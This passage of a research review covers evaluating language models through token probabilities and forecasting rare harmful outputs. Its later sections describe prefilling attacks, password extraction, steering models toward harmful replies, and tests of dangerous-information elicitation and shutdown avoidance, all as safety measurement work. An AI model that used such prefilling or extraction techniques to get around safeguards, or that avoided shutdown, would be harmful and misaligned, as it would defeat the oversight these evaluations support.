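2. Run the model once and read the logits at the next position.
3. Discard every token except the option letters.
4. Record the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer.

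The result of the third step can depend on which tokens the evaluator counts, because a vocabulary usually has several tokens for one letter, such as "A", "a" and "A" with a space in front. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.25, "a" 0.10 and "b" 0.02. An evaluator who counts only capitals records B, while one who adds the capital and lowercase probabilities gets 0.35 for A and 0.32 for B, and records A. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, pooled five spellings of True and did the same for False when testing whether a model could spot false statements about images. They did not test whether pooling changed any answers.

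The other approach scores the full text of each answer. The evaluator appends each option to the question, computes the option's log-likelihood, and picks the option with the highest score. The score is either the raw log-likelihood or the log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens (length normalisation).

Suppose a model is asked where the Colosseum is, and the options are "Paris" and "in the centre of Rome". "Paris" is one token with a log-probability of −2.5. "In the centre of Rome" is five tokens with a log-probability of −0.6 each, for a total of −3.0. "Paris" therefore has the higher total score, with a probability of about 8% against 5%. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −2.5 for "Paris" and −0.6 for "in the centre of Rome", so the correct answer now scores higher.

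Length normalisation introduces another bias, because a predictable ending raises the average log probability. Two tokens with log probabilities of −1.0 each have an average of −1.0. Adding a third token at −0.1 raises the average to −0.7, even though the longer text is less probable.

### Surface form competition

Another problem with scoring full answers by their raw probability is that it favours answers with common wording and few synonyms. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The right answer is the whirlpool bath, but a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so the probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable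 to "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can score higher.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by subtracting how probable the answer is after a short generic prompt:

score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | generic prompt)

If "whirlpool bath" has a log-likelihood of −12 after the question and −18 after the generic prompt, its corrected score is 6. If "puddle" has −9 and −11, its score is 2. "Whirlpool bath" scores higher because the question raised its log-likelihood more.

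They compared the methods on GPT-2 and GPT-3, both base models. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the percentages of right answers included:

| Benchmark | Raw | Divided by length | Corrected for wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
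| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

The correction scored highest on most of the benchmarks that Holtzman and colleagues tried, but no method scored highest on all of them. They suggest that length normalisation suits HellaSwag because its machine-written wrong endings are often odd regardless of the context. On ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, which have a high raw probability. The same model can score 33% or 58% on OpenBookQA depending on the method, so a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports which method they used.

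The evidence that competition between wordings causes the low raw scores is weaker than the accuracy gains suggest. In one example, the model has to explain why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, a 55-fold difference in probability between two equally good answers. When the researchers reversed the order and scored "the bar closed" after each explanation, it had a log-likelihood of about −12 in both cases. Reversing makes the scored text the same for every option, so wordings can't compete. If competition caused the low raw scores, reversing a whole benchmark in this way should have raised accuracy. Accuracy rose for four of eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which would hide some of the benefit.

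According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition cannot change the chosen answer if the probability on unlisted texts is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and unlisted texts have 0.2, adding all of the unlisted probability to the second option would raise it only to 0.4, so the first would still be ahead. But if the options have 0.10 and 0.05 and most of the probability is on unlisted texts, either could be ahead once that probability is counted.

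Letters have few alternative forms, so first-token evaluation mostly avoids the problem. It depends instead on the model starting its reply with a letter.

### How often the first token and the text disagree

Chat models often start a reply with something other than an answer letter, such as "Sure!" or an apology. *My Answer is C* measured the consequences in six chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral. The models answered MMLU questions and 414 survey questions about public issues, each asked ten times with the options in a different order. One prompt just told the model to select an option. Of two stricter prompts, one told it to give only a single letter and the other told it to start with one. A fourth prompt showed a sample question that ended in "Answer: C". A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies identified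 the chosen options in the written survey answers with 99% accuracy, compared with 55% for a simple search for a letter.

On the survey questions, the smallest Llama's first-token answer differed from its written answer in 66.2% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the largest. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in most models but did not remove it. The mismatch was usually higher when the prompt included a sample question than when it told the model to start with a letter. With "Answer: C" in the sample, the largest Llama's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so an evaluator who looked only at the first token would have reported opinions that largely reflected the sample.

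Refusals explain part of the mismatch. The smallest Llama refused as many as 51.4% of the survey questions, while the largest refused fewer than 10%. The smallest model also refused every question in the moral scenarios section of MMLU. First-token evaluation still recorded answer letters for these questions, so the model's score on that section came from answers it would not have given a user.

Written answers were also less sensitive to the order of the options in every model except Mixtral. With the single-letter prompt, the entropy of the smallest Llama's answers was 0.94 when measured from the first token and 0.38 when measured from the text, where 0 means the same answer every time. Some of this stability may come from refusals, since a model that always refuses a question counts as perfectly consistent.

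On MMLU, with the instruction to give only a single letter, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy of written answers | Questions with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 51.2% | 52.0% | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 41.0% | 51.4% |

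Comparing average accuracy misses much of the disagreement between the two methods. For the older Mistral model, they produced different answers to 15.1% of the questions, but the accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, tested base and chat models and found that answer probabilities agreed less often with the written answer in some base models. On MMLU, agreement ranged from 23.9%, for full-answer scoring of the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, to 84.5%, for letter scoring of the largest Llama 2 chat model. Letter scoring agreed with the written answer more often in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the base version at all three sizes, so chat training does not always reduce agreement.

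For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which both studies tested, Lyu and colleagues found that letters and text agreed on 81.4% of MMLU questions, while the figures in *My Answer is C* imply 48.6%. The most likely reason is that Lyu and colleagues ended the scoring prompt with "The correct answer is", after which a letter is a natural next word. The studies differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't show that the prompt caused the gap.

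A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested how consistent the first-token and written answers of four chat models were when questions had typos, swapped words or reordered options. Written answers were more consistent in the three models with high mismatch rates and about equally consistent in Mistral 7B v0.2, where the two methods rarely disagreed. Gemma 7B had the highest mismatch rate, 56.8%, and scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token but 50.8% by text. Correcting the first-token probabilities to remove the models' preference for certain letters did not close the gap. Wang and colleagues also tried reading the probabilities at a later position, since Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space. This helped slightly, but the written answers remained more robust.

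### Supplying the start of the reply

When a model's replies start with words other than the answer letter, an evaluator can write those opening words for it. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after it. They tested eight open chat models on 14 benchmarks, and each model's average accuracy rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most on average, and its MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%.

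Opening the reply with "my answer is:" also makes it much less likely that first-token evaluation will mistake the word "A" for an answer. Without that opening, a model may write "A possible answer could be C", which would be recorded as A.

However, supplying the start of the answer can change how the model responds. Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique from attacks on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The resulting score may be a fairly good measure of what the model knows, but it is a poor guide to whether the model would refuse.

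An evaluator may also not notice a problem, because restricting the options always produces a score. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed chat models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right after seeing only a short note. The allowed replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and three Qwen3 models, run with reasoning mode off, nearly always began by answering the quoted question. In the smallest model, the five allowed numbers together typically had a probability of about 3 in a quadrillion, but rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

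Those forecasts had an average AUC of 0.493 for predicting whether a reader model would be right, which is no better than guessing. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.615. That is still weak, and the forecasts had a slightly higher squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

A low total probability on the options is a warning sign, but the score can still be useful. Guo and colleagues also examined a common confidence measure in which the model judges whether its own answer is true. The words True and False together had almost no probability, and the probability of True alone did not help predict which answers were right. The probability of True relative to False did help, with an AUC of 0.860 on TriviaQA. A score can also be useless when the total probability is high. In a rating task, putting a space before each of the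 five ratings raised their total probability to 0.994 in one model, but all five then began with the same space token and got identical scores. Guo and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to look at the most probable token overall, let the model continue writing from that position, and check that the options begin with different tokens.

### Errors in reading written answers

Interpreting written answers introduces its own errors. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies from eight chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and compared their readings with three automatic methods. One took the most probable letter, one searched the text for set patterns, and one used xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table shows each method's agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,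 multiplied by 100. The xFinder figures are for its larger version.

| Method | No format required | Reasoning requested | Fixed format required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not tested | 94.1 |
| Pattern search | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| xFinder | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Between human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

All the methods did well when the prompt required a fixed format, but that requirement can lower the model's accuracy. On science and mathematics questions, average accuracy measured with xFinder was 47.2% when the prompt requested reasoning and 43.6% when it required a fixed format.

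The extractor's errors were also systematic. Human readers marked replies as invalid if they argued for one answer and then stated another. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 such replies, and the larger xFinder recognised only 1.9% of them as invalid. It recognised 10.9% of replies that argued for several answers as invalid. Sometimes the extractor answered the question itself. When given deliberately ambiguous replies to MMLU questions, it chose a letter in up to 58.9% of cases, and about two thirds of those letters were right. A model graded this way can receive credit for correct answers that the extractor supplied.

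Probabilities avoid this and can be steadier than written answers. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave Llama 3.1 8B various identities, such as "You are a female", before MMLU questions. Its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.013 when they used log-likelihood and 0.020 when they used written answers. This appears to contradict the results on option order, but the prompts were changed in different ways and the test covered only one model. The lower variation also doesn't show that the log-likelihood scores are more accurate.

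A stronger argument for probabilities is that they can reveal knowledge that a model fails to express in writing. *My Answer is C* reports that Hu and Levy (2023) advise against replacing probability measurements with prompts when the task translates easily into probabilities. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model distinguishes a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one by comparing their probabilities, without asking the model anything. A prompt also requires the model to understand the question and reply in a usable way. Base models often fail at this, and Wang and colleagues accept that scoring options was appropriate for these models because their written continuations were hard to interpret.

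Lyu and colleagues' data partly support this. On MMLU, full-answer scoring gave higher accuracy than written answers in nine of ten models. The advantage was larger for the base model in all four pairs of base and chat models (10.6 points against 6.2 for Llama 2 13B). On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, written answers were more accurate in seven of the ten models. Full-answer scoring therefore doesn't reliably reveal knowledge missing from written answers, and on some questions it gives a familiar falsehood the highest score. Even where it works, it is better evidence of what a model could answer than of what it does answer, as with the model whose threshold offset made it answer YES to everything.

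### Models that reason before answering

First-token evaluation is least suited to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, as many recent models do. The logits at the first position come from a single run of the network, before the model has written any reasoning, whereas later runs can use the reasoning written so far. If a question takes ten steps of arithmetic, the first-token score can reflect only what the network can compute in that one run.

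In symbols, the probability that such a model ends with a given answer is

p(answer | question) = Σ p(working | question) · p(answer | question, working)

where the sum covers every working the model might write. A first-token score uses only the answer probabilities for an empty working, which a reasoning model hardly ever produces in normal use.

Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, show how large the error can be. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text and is not specially trained to reason, on 4,241 school science questions. Reading the letter probabilities directly gave an accuracy of 80.76%. When they added "Let me think step by step." but still read the probabilities immediately, accuracy fell to 45.48%. Letting the model write out its reasoning first brought accuracy back up to 75.24%, even though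 the researchers counted 215 replies without a readable answer as wrong.

The early reading hardly measured knowledge. When Li and colleagues shuffled the options, 93.54% of the early answers were A, whatever A contained. Always choosing A would have scored 40%, because many of the questions had only two options. The hidden states still contained information about the right answer, since a probe trained on them found it 78.94% of the time. Rescaling the letter probabilities did not help, because the instruction had changed their order as well as their total.

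The effect depends on the wording and the benchmark. The short cue "Reasoning:" lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The longer instruction lowered accuracy from 82.48% to 28.47% on a set of questions about diagrams, but raised it from 93.31% to 99.11% on another benchmark. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the error by adding a fixed number of points. Li and colleagues recommend scoring the answer at the point where the prompt leads the model to give it.

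For a reasoning model, that point comes after the reasoning. In *Survey Response Generation*, a study of 32 million simulated answers to political surveys, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) read the option probabilities of two Qwen3 models at the first token after their reasoning. Methods based on token probabilities were still more likely to give invalid answers, especially with reasoning models. Forcing the model to fill in a short form with one of the listed options generally matched people's real answers better. The study compared the results with human survey answers, not with the model's own free text, so it shows which method simulates people best and only indirectly which one describes the model.

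Measuring the probabilities after the model has written its reasoning creates a different problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a phrase such as "therefore the answer should be: C" in the reasoning strongly skews the probabilities of the final answer. The model only has to repeat a letter it has already written, so a probability near 1 for C may be a poor measure of how likely C was to be right, or of whether a second attempt would reach the same conclusion.

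The probability of a response's first token is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* repeated its test of forced first tokens on further models, including larger and more recent ones, and again found that accuracy changed little between very probable and very improbable tokens. For some models, evaluators could not measure token probabilities at any position, because services such as those for Claude 3.5 and o3-mini did not provide log-probabilities, as *MORABLES* (2025) notes. An evaluator can instead have the model work through the same question several times and count the final answers. This estimates each answer's total probability across all the reasoning that could lead to it, but requires generating a complete reply each time.

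## Log-likelihood as a forecast of capability and of rare behaviour

Developers also use log-likelihoods to forecast behaviour they have not yet seen. Before paying for a large training run, they want to know how accurate the model will be, and before release, whether it will produce a dangerous output somewhere in billions of conversations. Direct tests often reveal little, because small models may score no better than guessing, and a test of a thousand queries will probably miss an output that appears once in a million. Log-likelihoods can change while the visible answers stay the same, so they could give an earlier signal if they reliably predict later behaviour.

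### From log-likelihood to accuracy

As developers spend more compute (the arithmetic operations used in training), the average log-likelihood that their models give to ordinary text improves along a smooth, predictable curve. Accuracy on a particular benchmark is much harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point in the scoring where the predictability disappears. They began with the log-likelihood of the right answer to one multiple-choice question and followed the calculation through to accuracy:

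1. Exponentiating the log-likelihood gives the probability of the right answer among everything the model could write, p(right).
2. Dividing p(right) by the total probability of the listed options gives the right answer's share among them.
3. The question scores 1 if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

One study tested five families of base models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely a score correlated with compute across the models and training checkpoints of one family. A correlation near 1 means the score on that question rises steadily with compute.

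On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the right answer. Exponentiating the log-likelihood did not change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. The proportion of questions above 0.75 fell to 40% when the score was the right answer's share of the probability assigned to the options, and it was lower still for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

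The damage therefore begins in the second step, which brings in the wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model gives both of them a higher probability than a smaller model does:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | −4.61 | −3.91 |
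| Right answer's share | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The log-likelihood improves because the probability of the right answer has doubled, but accuracy falls from 1 to 0 because the probability of the wrong answer has nearly quadrupled and is now higher.

The Brier score, here the sum of the squared gaps between each option's share and the outcome, changes smoothly instead of jumping between right and wrong. This did not restore the link with compute in the experiments, where the score correlated with compute about as well as the share did. The score is calculated from the shares, which the wrong answers have already affected. In the example it gets worse, as accuracy does.

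These shifts do not cancel out over many questions. Moving a little probability to the runner-up can change the answer, while moving it between two options that are far behind has no effect on accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers generally rose together as compute increased, but that for any given probability of the right answer, the probability on wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, and leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

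Log-likelihood is the easiest of these scores to predict, partly because it ignores the probabilities of the individual wrong answers, which also affect whether the model is right. A smooth curve shows that a developer can forecast the log-likelihood, but it is not evidence that the model's answers will improve at the same rate.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics", not because of fundamental changes in how models behave as they grow. The metric in the earlier example, which requires all five tokens of an answer to be right, is nonlinear. Multiple-choice accuracy is discontinuous because each question scores either 0 or 1.

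Du and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored models at intermediate stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, using accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. Performance began to improve only after the training loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token, had fallen below a certain level, and this was true of the two continuous metrics as well as accuracy.

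However, neither of the two continuous metrics is a log-likelihood. A probability that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 rises in equal steps on a log scale, but looks flat and then steep on an ordinary scale. The log-likelihoods of the right answers could therefore have been improving before the tipping point. If so, a developer might be able to use them to anticipate an ability, although the probabilities of the wrong answers would still affect when it showed up in accuracy.

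### Forecasting the average score on a benchmark

Developers usually need a forecast of a benchmark's average and can tolerate errors on single questions. A common method has two stages. It first predicts the log-likelihood of the right answers from compute, and then converts this into accuracy using a curve fitted to smaller models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared this with predicting accuracy from compute directly, using the formula

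−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is compute and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice benchmarks, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Log-likelihood tracked accuracy closely, with a fitted curve explaining more than 95% of the variation. They then fitted each method to the smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct formula had a mean relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the gap to compounding errors, since the second stage takes a forecast log-likelihood as its input and can amplify any error in it. A measure can therefore agree closely with accuracy in existing models and still make forecasts for the next model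 less accurate.

Their models all used the same training recipe, and most used the same mixture of data, which probably made the forecasts easier. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that the relation between loss and benchmark performance was close to linear, after suitable transformations, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The training data seem to matter especially. According to the review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss corresponds to capability if the training data stay the same, even when the model's size, architecture or tokenizer changes. A developer choosing between datasets can't rely on this finding, because the training data differ.

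Averaging the loss over tokens may also discard useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that predicts a language model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 benchmarks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve based on average loss. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

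### Scoring models on expert-written solutions

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues proposed replacing ordinary text with expert-written solutions to the kind of problem the evaluator cares about. The model reads a solution in a single forward pass, and the evaluator checks how well the model predicts each next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when it reads them in context.

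The method computes ten scores at every position. They include the log-likelihood of the expert's token, its rank among all tokens, whether it is among the model's top one, two, three or five choices, and the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. The method averages each score in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to positions where the prediction is uncertain. This gives 80 proxy metrics.

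Weighting by entropy can change a score considerably. Suppose the model's top choice matches the expert's token at two positions where the entropy is 0.1, but not at a third where it is 0.8. The plain average is 2/3, or about 0.67. The weighted average is (0.1 + 0.1) / 1.0 = 0.2, because the position where the model's prediction was most uncertain carries 80% of the weight, and its top choice there did not match.

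Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Three larger open models wrote the expert solutions, and the researchers kept solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They chose the metrics using four benchmarks and tested them on the other two, for every possible split. The average Spearman correlations with the models' real accuracy were:

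| Score | Correlation on new benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities | 0.33 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined in a linear formula | 0.81 |

The improvement depends on the choice of score and the weighting as well as on the expert text, since a version of log-likelihood computed on the same kind of text did no better than loss on web text. When limited to one metric, the selection procedure most often picked the share of rare tokens on which the model's top choice matched the expert's. Combinations of three metrics often included the model's entropy, weighted towards uncertain positions, and the share of tokens in its top five predictions, weighted towards common tokens. No metric was best for every benchmark.

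The 0.81 figure applies more to new benchmarks than to new models. The researchers chose the metrics using a random 60% of the models but tested the rankings on all 18, so most of the models had already influenced the choice. An evaluator also needs real scores on some benchmarks to fit the formula.

The metrics were also useful for choosing training data. The researchers used tiny models, some with 4 million parameters, to predict which of 25 datasets would produce better 1-billion-parameter models. With one metric, they correctly predicted the better dataset in more than 85% of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute. Predictions from the tiny models' benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to be as accurate.

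Results were more mixed when they forecast one model's accuracy from early in its training. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B and predicted its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 0.024 with the proxy metrics, 0.059 with loss and 0.055 with compute. But the proxy metrics were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, the forecast from the proxy metrics was off by 6.9 percentage points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right.

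Following an expert's solution is also easier than writing one. At each position the model sees the expert's earlier steps, so its own mistakes can't accumulate as they would in a long answer. This difference may matter most for agents, which have to recover from their own errors. Patel and colleagues did not test their metrics on agents, long documents or open-ended writing.

### Forecasting rare outputs

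Safety testers often want to estimate how likely a model is to do something it never did during the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base their forecast on the elicitation probability, the probability that a reply sampled for a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may have an elicitation probability of one in a million even if the model refuses every time an evaluator tries it. They studied whether models gave out dangerous chemical or biological information and whether, in questions with two options, they chose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

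The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to estimate the score that only one query in n exceeds.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of queries grows tenfold. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast probability is then 10^−2.67, or about 0.002, for the riskiest query in 10,000, about 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000, and about 0.07 for the riskiest in a million.

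The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution, and a straight line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with the smooth curves that relate loss to compute, so their main evidence for the line is how well its forecasts worked.

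They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and so relies mostly on ordinary queries. The errors below are average absolute differences in base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. All three rows concern dangerous information.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, from 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
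| The same, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Highest elicitation probability at deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |

In the first two rows, the Gumbel forecasts were wrong by a factor of about six or seven. The log-normal forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 test queries and about 11,000 with 1,000 queries. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were less precise, with an error of 1.7, or a factor of 50. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

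A deployment can be risky even if each query carries very little risk. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the probability of at least one bad output is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

They simulated deployments by drawing from sets of 100,000 queries, because checking a forecast for billions would have been too expensive. Applying the method to a real deployment therefore means extrapolating much further than they did. It also requires that the measured probability represents the behaviour, that the tail keeps its shape beyond the test set, and that users' queries resemble the test queries.

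### Whether a keyword's probability stands for the behaviour

In most of their experiments on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, or of a single keyword in that sentence, rather than how often a model gave useful instructions. Either probability takes only one forward pass to compute.

The sentence's probability underestimates how likely the behaviour is, because a reply can give the same information in many other words, or list the same ingredients in a different order. The keyword's probability can be too high, because the researchers measured it after the opening words of the sentence, when a model that would normally refuse has already begun to answer. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this measure assumes an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer. The errors of 0.84 and 0.76 come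 from keyword probabilities, so they show how well the method forecasts a keyword and only indirectly how well it forecasts harm.

The researchers therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The highest scores often still followed a roughly straight line, and the average log error for the riskiest query was 0.17. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that query's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. Counting keywords in full replies is much closer to measuring real behaviour, although the keyword can appear in replies that aren't useful and be missing from ones that are.

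A score based on one token can also miss behaviour that comes later in the reply. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) told models to keep a password secret and scored each attempt to extract it by the probability that the reply began with the password. They then sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The model revealed the password in 388 of them, but in 170 of those only after the first token.

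Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a judge instead of fixed phrases. The judge is a language model trained to rate whether a reply is harmful. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

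| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These results support the idea behind elicitation probability, since a model that refuses a request once may comply on a later attempt. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful replies to more.

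Drawing 10,000 replies to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They added a vector to the model's hidden states to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from this altered model, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of h(reply) × p(reply) / q(reply)

Here h is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 if not, p is the reply's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. A harmful reply that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

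Log-likelihoods are used more safely here than in the keyword method because they only determine how much each sampled reply counts, while the judge decides from the full text whether it was harmful. The estimate still depends on a fallible judge and on access to the model's weights. To validate the keyword method, which needs less compute, researchers would have to compare keyword probabilities with judged harm on the same queries.

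### Whether the tail keeps its shape

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested how well the line predicts the riskiest query. They worked out that the error in the forecast is approximately

forecast − actual = T + C − G

T is noise from fitting a line to a few random points. With ten points, it tends to make the forecast too high. C depends on how the tail bends. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line among rarer queries, and too low if they rise faster. G is the extra risk from a rare kind of query that appears at deployment but not in the test set, and it always makes the forecast too low.

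They then applied the method to 11 open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using real user prompts that a public dataset's moderation system had marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, every model's forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the real probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

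This is a serious failure, but the test was harsher than the original in some ways. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 test queries, and the range from 5 to 246 comes from the worst deployment size for each model. The test also covered only one behaviour in one dataset. In a separate analysis of a similar score for a small Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the error will be in the same direction each time, or that a fixed safety margin will cover it.

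Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, used 30% of the rewordings as test queries, and accurately predicted the probability that the riskiest of the remaining queries would exceed various thresholds. However, there were only a little over twice as many remaining queries as test queries, so the forecast required little extrapolation into the tail. The random split could also have put rewordings of the same request in both sets.

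### Whether deployment queries resemble test queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when this is false. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, but attackers can change their methods in response to the model, and users may find new uses for it.

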